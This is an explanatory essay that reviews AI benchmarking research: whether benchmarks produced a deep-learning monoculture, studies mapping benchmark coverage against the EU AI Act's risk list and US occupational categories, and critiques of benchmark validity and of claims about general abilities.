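Koch and Peterson (2024) argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that benchmarking helped turn AI research into an "epistemic monoculture", in which nearly everyone works on ever-larger deep learning models. They grant that this has brought remarkable achievements, but think it has also kept the field from overcoming old problems with explainability, ethical harms and energy use.

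Their evidence is a history in three parts, drawn from interviews and computational analyses. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) retell much of it in *Position*. Between 1956 and 1987, several theories of intelligence competed and researchers had no agreed way to choose between them, which contributed to cycles of excitement and disappointment. DARPA and other funders then shifted the field towards measurable progress on fixed tasks. Researchers converged on deep learning after 2012, when a neural network trained on graphics chips won the ImageNet image-recognition contest.

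The proposed explanation is that benchmarks reward only one quality. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* makes a similar argument and contrasts benchmarks with "organic" evaluation such as peer review and citation, where scientists reach agreement gradually and weigh several values. A method that is slightly less accurate but much easier to explain might do well under peer review but would rank lower on a leaderboard.

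Computer chess is an older example of a test that favoured one kind of method. According to historical work cited by Raji and colleagues, it drew AI researchers in the 1960s towards searching deep trees of possible moves. This worked well for chess, but the field neglected other problems and approaches.

The rival explanation is that deep learning won because it worked. Andrew Gordon Wilson, interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" before striking ImageNet results began to change minds. Wilson thinks that without such benchmarks, deep learning might have taken many more years to gain acceptance, or might never have gained it. On this account, benchmarks helped an unpopular idea succeed despite reviewers' tastes. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent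 Systems, similarly calls the deep learning revolution "a triumph for the benchmarking enterprise".

Both accounts predict that researchers would converge on deep learning after 2012, so the convergence isn't evidence for one over the other. They differ on whether some abandoned method would by now be better at something benchmarks don't measure, which nobody can observe. The timing is more informative. Speech and language research had been organised around shared benchmarks for about 25 years before deep learning took over, and different methods led during that time, so benchmarking alone doesn't seem to produce a monoculture. Large datasets and fast graphics chips became available much closer to the change.

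Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks can at least delay a good method. Researchers had proposed neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until the mid-2010s. Anyone trying a new method had to use software built around the older approach and beat systems that engineers had tuned for years. Lotfi and colleagues concede that benchmarks eventually validated neural translation. Computers in 1997 were also far too slow for it, so a different kind of evaluation might not have led to its adoption much sooner.

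Another of their examples is the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, which produce images by training two neural networks against each other. The paper did not claim to produce better images than existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference. But the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning, so the field could accept an idea that hadn't won on any benchmark.

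Companies may also have narrowed the range of AI research for their own reasons. Lotfi and colleagues cite research that found AI work involving the private sector to be less diverse and more influential than academic work. A company with enormous computing resources would favour methods that use them even without leaderboards. Benchmarking probably sped up the convergence on deep learning, but the evidence that it was the main cause is weak.

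### Exam questions and the EU's list of risks

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models most strictly when they pose "systemic risk". A code of practice attached to the law lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities, or behavioural tendencies, that developers should evaluate. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many benchmark questions test each one.

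They began with the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, which yielded a list of 23 widely used benchmarks. They kept five, including MMLU, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert-written questions that none of the documents mentioned. These six contain 194,955 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each question with every category it appeared to test. These are some of the results:

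| Category in the code of practice | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false things as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
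| Automated AI research and development | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI systems | 0 |

The large question counts are misleading. About 89,000 of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, because the classifier treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. TruthfulQA, which experts designed to draw out false statements, supplies only 738. The MMLU total is also inflated. The test has about 14,000 questions, but the study's figure of 115,700 matches the full download, which includes 99,842 practice questions from older tests. Those practice questions don't count towards MMLU scores, yet they make up about half of the whole corpus.

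To check the classifier, Prandi and colleagues had experts label 597 of the questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two raters agree on 95% of items and chance alone would produce 80%, kappa is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. Gemini's kappa was also 0.75 for capabilities, and 0.82 for propensities. Both are good, but Gemini missed about a quarter of the capability labels the experts had assigned, so counts like 17 and 31 are rough.

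This check provides little evidence about the empty categories. If 195 questions in the corpus tested a model's ability to evade oversight, a random sample of 597 would still have about a 55% chance of containing none of them. The zeros are believable mainly because of the exam format, which gives a model no supervisor to deceive and no computer to copy itself onto.

The result therefore depends much more on which benchmarks the study included than on the classifier. Prandi and colleagues removed tests of coding and mathematics because they saw little direct connection with safety. They also left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test, although their table shows that both OpenAI and Anthropic used it. They defend the selection as representative of the evidence companies publicly offer. That defense would be more convincing if they had kept SecureBio and left out Humanity's Last Exam. The study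 does establish that a company can't meet the code's requirements with general-knowledge exams.

### Agent tasks and the jobs people do

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) made a similar map for agents in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, using 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. Each benchmark had to let the system act in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and include at least some tasks that resembled real work.

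The researchers took their categories from O*NET, a US government occupational database that has 23 job families and 41 general work activities. They sampled 10,288 tasks, usually no more than 300 from one benchmark, and used GPT-5 to identify every job family and activity each task involved. They then compared the results with US employment figures.

Most of the benchmarking effort went to the computer and mathematical family, which employs 7.6% of American workers. Other families received very little of it, even those where people do most of their work on a computer:

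| Job family | Digital share of the work | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks covered work activities just as unevenly. They focused mostly on getting information and working with computers, which account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by how much the activity matters to it. Few tasks required interacting with other people.

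Wang and colleagues attribute this focus on software work mostly to convenience, since designers prefer tasks that they can describe in writing and that a program can check, as in SWE-bench. That explanation is plausible, but the study didn't measure how easy each kind of work is to check. Benchmark designers also tend to be programmers, who start with work they understand. And as Wang and colleagues point out, better software skills could help agents with many other jobs.

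GPT-5's labels agreed with human judgments about 90% of the time. Some disagreements have no right answer, such as whether building a music recommendation system counts as media work or computing. Errors at this rate couldn't explain computing's huge lead, but they could matter for the smallest categories. If GPT-5 mislabelled even one programming task in a hundred as legal work, the mistakes might outnumber the real legal tasks.

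The study also reports that the benchmarks together cover 13 of 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of 41 activities (85.4%). A category counts as covered if it has even one matching task, so these percentages can be high even when nearly all the effort goes to a few categories.

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) checked 452 public benchmarks for the same 41 activities and found only 24 covered. That is surprisingly few, since a set of benchmarks one-tenth the size covered more. The count is lower probably in part because this study labelled whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, so it could easily miss an activity that appears in a few tasks.

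It also applies some labels loosely. It lists 21 benchmarks under "assisting and caring for others", including nine versions of MMLU, a translation test, and WMDP, which measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons.

Coverage percentages also depend on the choice of categories, because broad categories are easier to cover than narrow ones. A percentage therefore means little without the list of categories used. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) considers O*NET's finer levels too detailed for consistent labelling, and its general level a poor fit for benchmarks. It groups 12,611 descriptions of job tasks into 18 categories of its own.

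### What an empty category can mean

When a survey finds no benchmark for a capability, it may be because nobody tests it, because companies or government institutes test it privately, or because a public test exists in a form that the survey didn't count.

The survey by Prandi and colleagues missed public tests of automated AI research, which is one of its five empty categories. The agent benchmarks collected by Wang and colleagues include MLE-Bench, from 2024, and MLGym, which both give agents machine-learning work. Chan and colleagues' complaint that such benchmarks mainly cover engineering, and not the choice of research ideas, describes the gap better than a count of zero.

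Legal work is scarce among agent benchmarks for a similar reason. Models do take law exams, but Wang and colleagues excluded tests in which the system only answers questions. They acknowledge that older benchmarks cover simple parts of many neglected jobs well. Passing a bar exam doesn't show that an agent can prepare a case, so there is a real gap, but some legal ability is tested. These counts also omit trials of chatbots with real patients, which directly test how a system deals with people but aren't benchmarks.

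Evading human oversight is harder to classify. Prandi and colleagues write that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous capabilities, but also mention that companies commission specialised and often confidential evaluations from groups such as METR and Apollo. They argue that tests outside the public record don't help with public accountability. That is a good reason to publish more results, but it doesn't show that developers are uninformed. Private tests can also steer research inside a company while leaving academics with nothing to work on.

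To show that nobody tests a capability, someone would have to search far beyond a list of popular benchmarks. Wang and colleagues included only two benchmarks for physical work, but part of that gap comes from the format their survey required. Many of the other benchmarks they looked at measured basic movements such as grasping, or showed the robot a picture of the goal instead of describing it in words, so they could not be matched to written job descriptions.

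### How often benchmarks come with evidence

Coverage studies largely assume that a benchmark measures what it claims to measure. Andrew Bean and colleagues examined that assumption in a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), they found that more than half of the benchmarks either used a contested definition of what they measured or did not define it. Slightly under half gave no argument or data to show that they measured what they claimed to.

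Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. Marie and colleagues found a similar weakness in translation research. A benchmark with no reported evidence may still be valid, so the counts don't fully support Branford and Kraft's description of many such benchmarks as "largely useless".

Researchers have long known about these problems. Dhar and colleagues sorted the complaints in 257 papers, published between 1981 and 2024, into 22 recurring concerns. Two language models labelled the papers, a third resolved conflicting labels, and the team checked every label by hand.

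Seven of the concerns do not appear in any of the 80 papers from 2022 to 2024. They include artifacts (accidental cues like those in GLUE's inference data) and the reliability of statistical tests. The share of papers about reproducibility rose from 1.7% to 15%. The share about whether better scores lead to better results in practice fell from 8.5% to 2.5%, or two papers.

The numbers are too small to show that researchers have lost interest. A concern that normally appears in 3% of papers has about a 9% chance of being absent from a sample of 80. For artifacts, the absence is misleading, because at least two papers on such cues appeared in 2024, including one by Balepur and colleagues. Dhar and colleagues say they aimed for a representative collection and may have missed relevant work.

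They also examined the checklists that authors complete when submitting papers to two major groups of conferences. The ACL's checklist covers eight of the 22 concerns, and the checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, covers six. Both include a question about statistical significance, but neither includes one about whether a test measures the ability it is named after. Adding that question would take little effort, although Bean's figure for statistical tests suggests that asking isn't always enough.

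Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 critical studies of benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They started from the paper by Raji and colleagues and followed citations in both directions, leaving out most papers that introduced or used benchmarks. This is a sensible way to collect objections, but it can't show how many benchmarks the objections apply to.

### Whether a benchmark can measure a general ability

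Raji and colleagues object to the idea that a large enough set of tasks can measure something as broad as "language understanding" or "visual understanding". They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a 1974 *Sesame Street* book that is supposed to contain everything in the world. It has a Carrot Room and a hall for very light things, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

Raji and colleagues object partly to how designers choose a benchmark's contents. If a benchmark tested a general ability, one would expect its tasks to come from some theory of that ability. ImageNet's categories came from twelve branches of WordNet, a database of word meanings, and range from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". About 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States. GLUE's designers chose from tasks that colleagues found interesting, and the benchmark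 barely tests how context changes what a speaker means. Raji and colleagues don't think that adding more tasks would help.

Averaging also gives a point gained on one task the same value as a point gained on another, even when the tasks require different levels of accuracy. Raji and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for identifying irises, but someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat needs at least 99%.

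Raji and colleagues also worry about how people use benchmark scores. Microsoft described DeBERTa's result on SuperGLUE as "an important milestone toward general AI", although the model's lead over people depended on one task with a doubtful human score. They would limit benchmarks to specific, practical tasks. For broader abilities, they suggest other methods, such as sets of test items designed to cover a problem systematically, close analysis of errors, and experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributed.

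The best reply is that a benchmark can identify better methods without covering everything. Deep learning stood out on ImageNet, despite its odd collection of dogs and beaches, and went on to succeed in speech and translation. Pretraining did well on GLUE's convenient mixture of tasks and proved useful almost everywhere. Voorhees defended TREC's test collections in much the same way.

It isn't clear why benchmarks give reliable rankings, or when they will. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, treats it as an open question why the rankings stay reliable after so many researchers have tuned their methods to the benchmarks. The successes are also easier to remember than the failures. One failure is that SuperGLUE would have ranked ChatGPT well below older models that had been trained on its tasks.

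The reply is also about methods, while Raji and colleagues are mostly concerned with claims about what a system can do. ImageNet scores could correctly rank one design above another and still be a poor guide to how well either recognises a wedding in India. Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise observe that scientists now use benchmarks to justify claims that the benchmarks were not designed to support.

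*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) proposes a way to test this kind of criticism. Designers would begin with a theory of the ability they claim to measure and check that a system without that ability would fail the test. Kalaitzidis would abandon the proposal if ordinary benchmarks predicted behaviour in new conditions at least as well. Researchers could run that comparison for any benchmark whose name implies a general ability, but they would need results from outside the benchmark, such as code reviews by maintainers or decisions by patients, which are expensive to collect.
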